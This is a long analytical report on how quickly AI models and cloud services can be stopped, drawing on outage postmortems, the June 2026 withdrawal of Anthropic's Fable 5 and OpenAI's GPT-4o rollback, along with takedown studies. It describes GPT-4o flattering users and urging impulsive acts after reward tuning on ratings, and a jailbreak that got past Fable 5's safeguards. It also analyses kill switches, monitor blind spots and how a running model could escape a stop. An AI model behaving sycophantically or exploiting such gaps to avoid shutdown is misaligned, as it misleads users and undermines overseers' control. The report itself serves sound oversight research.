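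Once engineers know what to change, they can often change it quickly. At Cloudflare, engineers had a good file in place worldwide within an hour of the diagnosis. Recovery after the fix was slow at AWS, where a management program had to renew its connections with a huge number of physical servers. So many attempts piled up that they timed out before finishing. AWS had no established procedure for this, and almost two hours passed before engineers cut the incoming work and restarted the program on selected machines.

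Even an official duration can be ambiguous. Google Cloud lists a total duration of 14 hours 55 minutes for a cooling failure in July 2026, but the start and end times in the same record are 12 hours 28 minutes apart.

### Changes that reach every server at once

Large services can send a setting to all their servers within seconds or minutes. Google's outage began when someone inserted a policy with blank fields into a database that copies itself around the world within seconds. The program reading it crashed in every region. Cloudflare refreshes its file on bot traffic every few minutes to respond to attackers' changing tactics. When a faulty version exceeded the entry limit, the software that routes customers' traffic crashed.

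A stop order could travel through the same channels as the fault. Cloudflare's fix did, and the good file had reached the whole network six minutes after engineers halted the bad ones. The company now plans more global kill switches for individual features. Each switch would also take effect everywhere at once, so a mistake in one, or a false alarm, could cause another worldwide outage.

Google already had such a switch in June 2025. According to Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, Google's engineers had built a "red button" into the new code to turn off that part of the program. After finding the cause, they still needed about 15 minutes to get the button ready and another 15 to roll it out. BTW Media points out that the command had to travel through the damaged system. Forty minutes in total is a good result, but it is much longer than the seconds the fault took to spread.

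A push also works only on machines that can still receive it. CrowdStrike's faulty update went to security software on customers' Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected machines, or roughly 109,000 for each minute the update was available. Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet fetched it, but the others were crashing and restarting in a loop. Meyers (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that repairs were manual at first and that CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques three days later. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations had recovered by 29 July, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

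### Staged rollouts

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent updates of this kind to everyone at once. It now releases these updates in stages too, which is safer but means that later groups of machines go longer without the new protection.

Google had also staged its rollout, installing the new code region by region from 29 May 2025, but only a particular kind of policy change could trigger the defective part, and none arrived until 12 June. In the report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, Google explained that the code lacked a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn the new function on one region at a time.

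OpenAI's rollout of a new monitoring program spread a fault faster than the symptoms appeared. The program had passed a test on a group of servers too small to show the problem, and OpenAI then installed it on all its server groups in 29 minutes. The servers had stored copies of the addresses they needed to find one another, which hid the damage for up to 20 minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline, alerts fired at 15:13, and the change continued to reach new groups until 15:20. A rule that automatically paused the rollout at the first alert might have spared some of those groups.

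Cloudflare made the database change behind its outage gradually, which was supposed to reduce the risk. But the gradual change caused the network to alternate between good and bad files, which made the fault harder to recognise.

Changes planned in stages can also happen all at once by mistake. Engineers at a Google site in the central United States meant to upgrade network routers one at a time over several days, with checks in between. Through a procedural error, a technician received the full list of replacements without instructions to spread them out, and unplugged every cable on it within 13 minutes. Warnings did not reach the engineer in time. Google's systems took about 19 minutes to move traffic elsewhere, and the company expects a new automated system to do this in about five minutes.

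Stopping a model everywhere at once and restarting it in stages is usually better than shutting it down gradually. Suppose a model running in ten equal regions produces 10 harmful outputs a minute in total. If the operator stops one region every half hour, starting immediately, the other nine produce 1,350 more harmful outputs before the last one stops.

### When engineers lose their own controls

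OpenAI found the cause of its December 2024 outage almost at once but could not act on it. It runs its servers with Kubernetes, a program that manages large groups of machines through a part called the control plane. A new monitoring program made thousands of machines send demanding requests to the control plane simultaneously. Engineers had to use the control plane to remove the program, but it was too overloaded for them to access.

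They tried three approaches in parallel: shrinking the groups of servers, blocking access to the management interface to stop new requests, and adding capacity. The first group recovered 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last took more than three hours longer.

Two of OpenAI's planned remedies would affect shutdowns. Emergency access to the control plane in any circumstances would help with any kind of stop. Making the data plane less dependent on the control plane would improve reliability, because models would keep answering when the management system fails. But a harmful model could also keep running while nobody could send a command to stop it, which makes the emergency access more important.

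At AWS, engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. For almost three hours, customers could not open or update support cases. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but a separate program gave it invalid account data, so the system blocked legitimate users. Cloudflare's customers had trouble logging in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. A deployer that needs its host's website or help desk to stop an agent could likewise be unable to stop it during an outage.

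In London, a safety device kept the emergency generators from starting. One of the data centre's two power feeds was off for maintenance when a cable fault cut the other. The controllers that start the generators measured normal voltage on the feed under maintenance, although an open breaker kept that power from reaching the building, so they left the generators off. When engineers tried to switch to the generators remotely, the controller blocked the command for the same reason. Both of the site's controllers used identical logic, so the second one didn't help. Power returned after 54 minutes, when engineers connected a standby supplier.

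According to the blog, most major failures in systems that are already very reliable involve either an attempt to fix something minor or a component meant to improve reliability. OpenAI's monitoring program and AWS's self-updating address system were both meant to improve reliability, and a kill switch would be too. A kill switch is less likely to fail along with the system it controls if it runs on separate machines, with its own login and network connection.

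### How long incidents usually last

Eight famous outages are a poor guide to ordinary ones, which may never get a public account. On its page of post-event summaries, AWS promises a public account only for events with broad and significant impact. The blog Surfing Complexity lists nine outages that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026, including one at Anthropic for which it found no details of what had failed.

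For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI posted on their status pages up to August 2024. They analysed 537 reports, of which only about 6 per cent included a postmortem.

| Provider | Resolved within 30 min | Within 3 hours | Within 10 hours | Longer than a day |
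|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 83% | 91% | 8% |
| Character.AI | 23% | 69% | 91% | 6% |

Median times for the eight services studied ranged from 46 minutes for Anthropic's API to 79 minutes for ChatGPT. The means were much higher, from about two hours to almost four.

To see why the mean misleads, suppose a service has ten incidents, nine lasting one hour and one lasting 30 hours. The median is one hour, but the mean is 3.9 hours, which isn't close to the length of any of the incidents. (Character.AI's actual median and mean are 1.00 and 3.95 hours.) The mean is still the right number for estimating total harm over many incidents if harm accumulates at a constant rate. It doesn't help in choosing a deadline, because that depends on how many incidents would overrun it. The mean is even more misleading when harm doubles. If harm doubled every hour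 and the targets never ran out, it would grow about 15-fold in 3.9 hours but about a billion-fold in 30 hours.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, about four in five of the incidents that lasted more than 10 hours also lasted more than a day. Some of these may be small problems that nobody hurried to fix. In Microsoft's records, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve for that reason. If the same is true at OpenAI and Anthropic, a company would fix an urgent problem faster than these durations suggest.

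The durations also include work that a shutdown doesn't need. Checking that a fix was stable took between 44 and 83 per cent of the total time, depending on the service. Chu and colleagues think part of this is the time a fix takes to reach every server. A shutdown would also take time to reach every server, so not all of the checking time can be subtracted.

On the other hand, the measured times start at the first status message, normally the one announcing an investigation, rather than at the first failure. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, users' complaints rose at about 17:30 and OpenAI announced its investigation at 17:56. Engineers identified the problem at 20:39, 2 hours 43 minutes after the announcement, and had a fix in place ten minutes later.

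All of this evidence comes from what the companies chose to post, and the services have grown much larger since 2024. Chu and colleagues argue that a large failure is hard to hide because users complain publicly, but that argument doesn't apply to harm users don't notice.

### Faults that cause no errors

Microsoft's internal records cover some of these quieter faults. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as the one Microsoft uses to sell access to GPT models. People rather than monitoring programs discovered 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors were often adapted from tools built for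 something else.

In 14.5 per cent of the most serious AI incidents, the model ran normally but returned a bad answer, which Chen and colleagues call invalid inference. Most of these incidents involved poor or meaningless replies, but in about a quarter, the filters that block harmful requests and outputs failed. Users were often the ones who reported invalid inference.

One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls had failed over the past hour. With steady traffic and no earlier errors, a fault that breaks every call would set it off in 2.4 minutes. A fault that breaks 5 per cent of calls would take 48 minutes, and one that breaks 3 per cent would never set it off. If one AI answer in 100,000 were harmful, that rate would be 1/4,000 of the threshold, and the monitor would not count a harmful answer as a failure anyway. Engineers can lower the threshold,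 but then the monitor raises more false alarms.

AI incidents also took about 72 per cent longer to resolve on average. Microsoft withheld the actual durations, so the study gives only that ratio. The gap appeared for every type of remedy. AI incidents take longer partly because one symptom can have many causes. A strange answer might come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a programming error or a customer's misuse.

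Rollbacks resolved 15.2 per cent of the serious AI incidents. New code resolved only 7.6 per cent, although programming errors had caused 21.5 per cent. Engineers under time pressure often treated the symptom before the cause. In one case, a customer had found a way around a limit on request size, and engineers blocked that customer before enforcing the limit for everyone.

### A range for hosted services

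The outages with the best timing records give a rough range for three parts of shutdown latency at a large company with engineers on call. Execution runs from the diagnosis to the first effective fix, and propagation runs from then until the fix has reached every server.

| Part | Controls working | Controls damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a conspicuous fault | 2 to 30 min | 2 to 30 min |
| Execution | 10 to 50 min | 35 to 80 min |
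| Propagation | Seconds to 15 min | 1½ to 3 hours |
| Total, without decision time | 12 to 95 min | About 2 to 5 hours |

The detection range covers Google, Cloudflare and the April 2024 ChatGPT outage, but GitHub's 77 minutes falls outside it. When the controls worked, execution took between ten minutes (ChatGPT) and 47 minutes (Cloudflare). Google's policy data reached every region in seconds, while its red button took 15 minutes. The figures for damaged controls come from AWS and OpenAI.

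The execution and propagation times in these outages are probably longer than a deliberate stop would need, because the engineers were trying to restore a service, not just turn it off. The last three hours of OpenAI's outage, for instance, included waiting for servers that were all trying to download the same resources as they restarted. But a smaller host without engineers on duty at night could easily be slower.

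Diagnosis adds more time, from three minutes at OpenAI in December 2024 to 2 hours 43 minutes in the ChatGPT outage in April of that year. When the harmful outputs plainly come from one model, an operator can skip much of the diagnosis and switch the model off without knowing why it misbehaves. Operators can't shorten detection in the same way, and the outage records set no upper limit on how long a fault that produces no errors could go unnoticed.

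## How long it has taken to withdraw AI models

Turning off a model should be quicker than repairing a cloud service. Two withdrawals are documented well enough to check this. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users on the evening it received a government order. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o with an older one.

### The afternoon of 12 June 2026

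Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June.

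For the next day's events, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a person at Anthropic on the first call, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the written order. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, found when access ended that day by running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding.

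| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out, and both models stay up |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control directive |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and coding tool |
| 9:57 p.m. | His script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 p.m. | His script gets an error message |

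The two sides argued for at least 4 hours 21 minutes before the government put its order in writing. Another 4 hours 38 minutes passed before Willison lost access, which fits Axios' report that users were cut off by about 10 p.m.

Part of that second interval was also spent arguing. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realised it would force the models offline, and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. Anthropic doesn't say in its statement when it told its engineers to act, so the technical work may have taken much less than 4 hours 38 minutes. The error message that Willison received already recommended another model and linked to Anthropic's statement, so the company had spent part of the evening preparing for customers' questions.

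Nobody can calculate the full shutdown latency, because it isn't clear that there was a first harmful act. Anthropic said it had seen no jailbreak that led to a harmful result. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the technique, but Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. If someone first misused the model on the day of its release, the latency was roughly three to four days, depending on the hour.

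### Two accounts of the calls

Officials say they asked politely first, in talks that began early on Friday and went on for hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said that staff had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, for *They screwed us*, that Anthropic at first said it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real.

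People close to Anthropic deny most of this. They say that a national security threat was mentioned on the 1 p.m. call but no details were given, that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Most of these speakers are anonymous, and all have an interest in defending their own side. But they agree that officials asked Anthropic by phone to withdraw the models, and that Anthropic kept them available until it received a letter. If the talks did begin in the early morning, the decision took several hours longer than the table shows.

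Officials and Anthropic disagreed partly about facts that nobody could have settled in 90 minutes. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that it was narrow, and later tested the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. The company and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence, so an official who wants a stop within hours has to order it before knowing who is right.

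Doubts about the letter's legality did not add to the delay. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic also objected to the letter, but complied that evening and argued afterwards. A company that went to court first could have kept its model running for much longer.

### Why everyone lost access

The directive covered only foreign nationals. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the ban included some of Anthropic's employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. Its other models remained available.

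Anthropic had found it easier to cut off a single customer. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked it to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. In that case Anthropic knew which account to close, but a developer can carry out a narrow order only if it already has records showing which users the order covers.

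Companies that resell access to the model also had to withdraw it. GitHub (2026) announced the suspension of Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, in a notice dated 12 June. If GitHub dates its notices by California time, the notice came at most 9 hours 39 minutes after the directive.

Restoring the models took about nineteen days. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where two federal agencies judged its first changes inadequate, according to the official quoted by Axios. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks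 more harmless programming requests. The models were unavailable for about a hundred times as long as it had taken to cut them off after the directive. A developer that expects to lose a product for weeks has a strong reason to dispute a shutdown request, even one meant to last only an evening.

### The GPT-4o rollback

No government was involved in the GPT-4o case, so OpenAI only had to notice its mistake and agree to undo it. It had trained an update that combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline.

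| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users goes well |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
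| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | All free users have the previous version, with paying users to follow |

The last entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI says the whole rollback took around 24 hours.

As a quick, partial remedy, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night it recognised the problem, without replacing the model. OpenAI says it did this to reduce much of the harm, but gives no measurement of how well it worked.

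The full rollback was slower because OpenAI was replacing the model as well as removing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, who expected answers throughout. OpenAI says the rollback took the day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, got an error message and had to choose another model themselves.

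A faster rollback would have reduced users' exposure to flattery only modestly. If OpenAI released the update evenly over one day and withdrew it evenly over another, each of those days exposed users to as much flattery as 12 hours at full traffic. The three days in between add 72 hours, for a total of 96. An instant rollback would have removed 12 of those 96 hours, or fewer if the new instructions were already helping. Recognising the problem a day earlier would have removed 24.

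OpenAI could have avoided all 96 hours by acting on the testers' doubts. It had no test for flattery at that stage and gave more weight to the favourable trial than to the testers' impressions. It has since promised that such impressions can block a release.

### What slows a withdrawal

A withdrawal may also have to reach partner clouds that offer the model. If a reseller forwards each request to the developer, the developer's block cuts off the reseller's customers too. If a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, it has to stop the model separately, and propagation lasts until the slowest partner has finished. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all offered Fable 5. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say when each of them stopped, only that they would restore access after Anthropic's own services did.

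Customers' software can make a partial stop less effective. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned businesses to look for indirect routes to the models. A program might request "the latest model" without naming it, or try a second supplier when the first rejects the request. If one cloud is still running the model, such a program may switch to it automatically.

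Credentials matter most when a developer wants to cut off one customer and leave the model running for others. Some servers check every request against a current list of valid keys, so a cancelled key fails as soon as the list updates. Others issue a temporary pass and accept it until it expires. If passes last an hour and are issued at random times, a cancelled customer would keep access for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. In those 30 minutes, an agent taking six actions a minute could take 180 more.

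Anthropic removed the model itself, so Willison's key was still valid but led to a "not found" error. In his log, access went from working to failing within 61 seconds. This measures only one customer on one route, but it suggests that the final step was fast and that most of the evening was spent on other things. Neither Anthropic's withdrawal nor OpenAI's depended on cancelling keys, so neither company's account includes how long a cancelled key kept working.

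Work in progress creates a different kind of delay. The model took up to five seconds to answer Willison's greetings, so letting such calls finish would barely delay a shutdown. An agent's task may run for hours, but it consists of many calls, and the next one fails once the model is gone. The program running the agent may then retry, stop halfway through a change to a database, or continue with another model. Continuing with a weaker model was acceptable in June because the government was concerned about Fable 5's particular skills. Switching to a weaker model would not help if the harm came from the agent's instructions, because the replacement would follow them too.

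An operator may let some tasks finish because interrupting them would be dangerous. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators grounded in March 2019. Their order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing. An operator who lets an AI system finish tasks in the same way has to count the time they take in the propagation period.

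### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Withdrawals such as these are unusual among recorded cases of AI harm, according to Perez's study. He had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify 1,400 incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

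The other 241 incidents ended in five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system, acting in real time | 32 |

Institutions were therefore responsible for 87 per cent of the stops. An automatic switch acted in only 13 per cent.

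Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running, and found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases, someone already had a usable way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

That last split depends heavily on one rule. Perez counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal duty and remedy they could enforce. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either, so another researcher might call many of those gaps technical. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 as technical would make the two groups equal. Of the 506, 236 involve informational harm, the category most likely to contain deepfakes.

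The evidence that agents mostly lack a technical stop is narrower than it appears. It comes from 35 incidents, 30 of which Perez classified as technical gaps. Of those, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents of the kind that delete databases.

In 80 per cent of cases, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. The first figure is inflated because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. They can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

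This evidence supports the broad claim that most reported incidents ran their course and that people ended most of the rest. The 80 per cent figure can't serve as an estimate for AI harm in general, because a fault that a company stops quietly may never appear in the database, and Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. His categories also record whether a stop happened but not how long it took, so the 241 stops add very little to the evidence on timing.

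### The range so far

| Withdrawal | Measured from | Time until complete |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own services | Written directive | About 4 h 38 min |
| Fable 5, GitHub Copilot | Written directive | At most 9 h 39 min |
| GPT-4o, return to previous version | Start of rollback | About 24 h |

Execution and propagation together took somewhere between four and a half hours and a day. The Fable 5 figure includes some decision time, and the GPT-4o figure leaves out the time between the order and the first change. Cloud engineers with working controls needed about 10 to 65 minutes for the same two steps. They were ending outages that cost their companies money every minute, whereas Anthropic was removing a product it believed to be safe and OpenAI was trying not to cause an outage.

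A developer facing an obvious emergency could probably act faster than either company did, but no timed case shows this. According to Perez, Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts, which gives only an upper limit on how long the removal took. The 16 hours that xAI's faulty Grok update stayed live include the time it took to notice the problem. That leaves two withdrawals with usable timings, by different companies. Neither has a separate figure for how long the withdrawal took to carry out, or a time at which any partner cloud stopped serving the model.

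## What takedown records show about removing content and code

Withdrawing a model does not remove its earlier outputs. An image that a chatbot posted yesterday stays online, and anyone who wants it gone has to request a takedown, the removal of content or code from the platform that hosts it. Social networks and code-sharing sites have handled such requests for years, and their records include hundreds of thousands of timed removals, compared with two usable timings for AI models.

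### From notice to re-upload

A takedown begins when a user, a police force or a copyright owner reports an item, or when the platform's own software flags it. A reviewer compares the item with the law and the platform's rules. If it violates either, the platform deletes it or hides it in the countries where it is illegal. The report or flag ends detection time, the review is decision time, and deleting or hiding the item is execution.

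A takedown removes one item at one address. To find copies, the platform computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and checks new uploads against it. The simplest hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use hashes that can match files that look alike. People who want to get past the check crop a video or film it from a screen, then upload it again. Someone has to find each altered version before the platform can add its hash to the list. The content can therefore keep spreading as long as anyone has a copy and wants to share it.

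### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported it. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it, within minutes of a call from the police. Facebook did not publish the time of that call.

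Removing the original did little to stop the video from spreading, because someone had already posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan. In the next 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times, or more than 1,000 times a minute. Facebook's matching system blocked over 1.2 million of these attempts, and the company removed about 300,000 copies after they had appeared. Facebook did not say how many views those copies got, but at only ten views each, they would have had 750 times as many views as the original.

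By the threshold 1 − 1/R, blocking 80 per cent of uploads shrinks an outbreak only if each visible copy leads to fewer than five new attempts. Facebook also had no control over the copies on other sites and on television, which kept supplying new uploads. Rosen counts more than 800 visually distinct versions in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Some came from people trying to defeat the matching, and others from people who had filmed their televisions. Facebook began comparing soundtracks as well, which caught some versions whose picture had changed too much to match.

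Rosen explains that Facebook's software failed to detect the video because it had been trained on too few videos of this kind, and that a looser setting would have flooded reviewers with harmless streams of video games. The first user report went into a slower queue because Facebook prioritised reports about recently ended streams only if they concerned suicide. Rosen also rejects a television-style broadcast delay, partly because it would have delayed users' reports too.

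Facebook later said it had removed 4.5 million attack-related items. A year after the attack, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies of the video still on the site.

### How much harm a 24-hour rule prevents

Most posts attract nearly all their attention early. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, measure this with a post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half of its direct responses. They cite a 2023 survey that put the half-life at 24 minutes on Twitter (now X), 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram, 24 hours on LinkedIn, 8.8 days on YouTube and 3.75 months on Pinterest. A rule requiring removal within a day looks useless on Twitter, where a day is 60 half-lives.

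Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that it still helps. In their model, each harmful post leads directly to n further harmful posts on average, and each of those leads to n more. They assume n is below 1, so every chain eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts including the first. Removing each post after a delay D cuts n to a smaller number n′, the responses that arrive before removal. The share of posts avoided is then

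1 − (1 − n)/(1 − n′).

The responses thin out slowly. After a delay D, the share of direct responses still to come is (c/(c + D))^θ, where c is 30 seconds and θ sets how quickly people forget the post. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted this curve to two sets of tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with #climatescam and about 279,000 with #americafirst or a variant.

For #climatescam, the median n was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.5 minutes. On the fitted curve, nearly 14 per cent of direct responses arrive more than a day after the post. Removal at 24 hours therefore lowers n from 0.75 to about 0.65 and cuts the average chain from 4 posts to about 2.8, a 29 per cent reduction. For #americafirst, with a median n of 0.44 and a half-life of 14 minutes, the reduction is 13 per cent. Late removal has a larger effect on the more contagious topic because each response prevented would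 have led to more posts. Schneider and Rizoiu advise people who flag content to concentrate on posts with n above 0.8, where they expect removal to prevent more than half the harm.

These results hold only if the platform also finds every harmful response and removes each one 24 hours after it appears. The benefit is much smaller if the platform removes only the first post. The table shows both cases, calculated from the model's formulas with the median values.

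| Removal after | #climatescam, every post | #climatescam, first post only | #americafirst, every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 17% | 19% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 9% | 12% |

Removing only the original post after one hour prevents less spread than removing the original and every copy after two days. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook removed the original video quickly, but the video spread mostly through copies.

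The curve may overestimate late engagement on some platforms. With Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, it would leave about 35 per cent of responses to come after 30 hours. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured engagement with more than two million Facebook posts from American news sources and found that only 10 per cent came after 30 hours. In ordinary times, Facebook's removals prevented 21 per cent of the engagement they predicted for the removed posts. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and those removals prevented less than 1 per cent of the predicted engagement.

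### What happens when removal takes weeks

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, mainly because it uses the delays that platforms actually report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record each removal in a public database. Truong and colleagues measured the time from posting to removal in the 512,569 records from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason.

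| Platform | Records | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The averages come from fitted curves that understate the longest delays, so Truong and colleagues call them optimistic. But the averages may also overstate delays in another way, because platforms file over 99 per cent of removals as breaches of their own terms, without judging legality, and the quickest automatic removals could well be among those. Copyright accounts for 92 per cent of the records behind the YouTube figure. Hate speech stayed up on YouTube for an average of 12 days.

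Truong and colleagues then simulated a social network of 10,006 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter, in which 1 per cent of new posts were illegal. At each step the platform had a fixed chance of finding an illegal post and deleting it from every feed. They ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without. When removal took under nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, the number of views and the number of people reached by roughly 95 to 100 per cent. When it took an average of one day, views and people reached fell by only about 60 per cent. When it took more than 46 days on average, as it did on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, it had no measurable effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

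With a one-day delay, Truong and colleagues' more pessimistic study reports a larger benefit (60 per cent) than Schneider and Rizoiu's more optimistic one (13 to 29 per cent). Part of the gap comes from how the two models handle copies. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the platform deletes a message from all feeds at once, while in Schneider and Rizoiu's model it waits a full day after each new post. The delays also differ. Truong and colleagues use an average of one day, so the platform removes half the posts within 17 hours and some almost immediately, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu's model removes nothing before 24 hours.

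The simulation's time step probably also affects the results. The step appears to be one day, since accounts post at daily rates and delays are in days. A post with an average lifetime of one day has a 63 per cent chance of removal at each step, close to the reported 60 per cent drop in views. With an average lifetime of nine hours, the chance is 93 per cent, close to the reported 95 per cent drop. The nine-hour threshold may therefore be due more to the length of the step than to how users behave. A model with daily steps also cannot show what happens to a post that gets half its responses in 24 minutes.

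The two studies agree that removing content within hours of posting prevents a useful share of the harm, while removing it after a month prevents very little. They seem to conflict because Schneider and Rizoiu tested a rule by assuming that platforms would meet its deadline, counted from the moment of posting, while Truong and colleagues tested what platforms did.

### Legal deadlines and recorded performance

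Legal deadlines for removing content are far shorter than the recorded delays. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to comply with a removal order from a national authority. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. In February 2026, India cut its limit for official removal orders from 36 hours to three, and its limit for complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

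The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removing illegal content, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe it as setting one of 24 hours. Truong and colleagues point out that it requires platforms to act "expeditiously". The Act replaced stricter national laws such as Germany's, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days to remove other illegal content.

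TikTok's European records for 2024 allow a rough comparison by type of content.

| Content | Deadline | Clock starts | Average time online, TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1 hour (EU) | Official order | 8 days |
| Intimate images without consent | 48 hours (US), 2 hours (India) | Request or complaint | 6 days |
| Hate speech, if obviously illegal | 24 hours (Germany, before the Act) | Complaint | 10 days |

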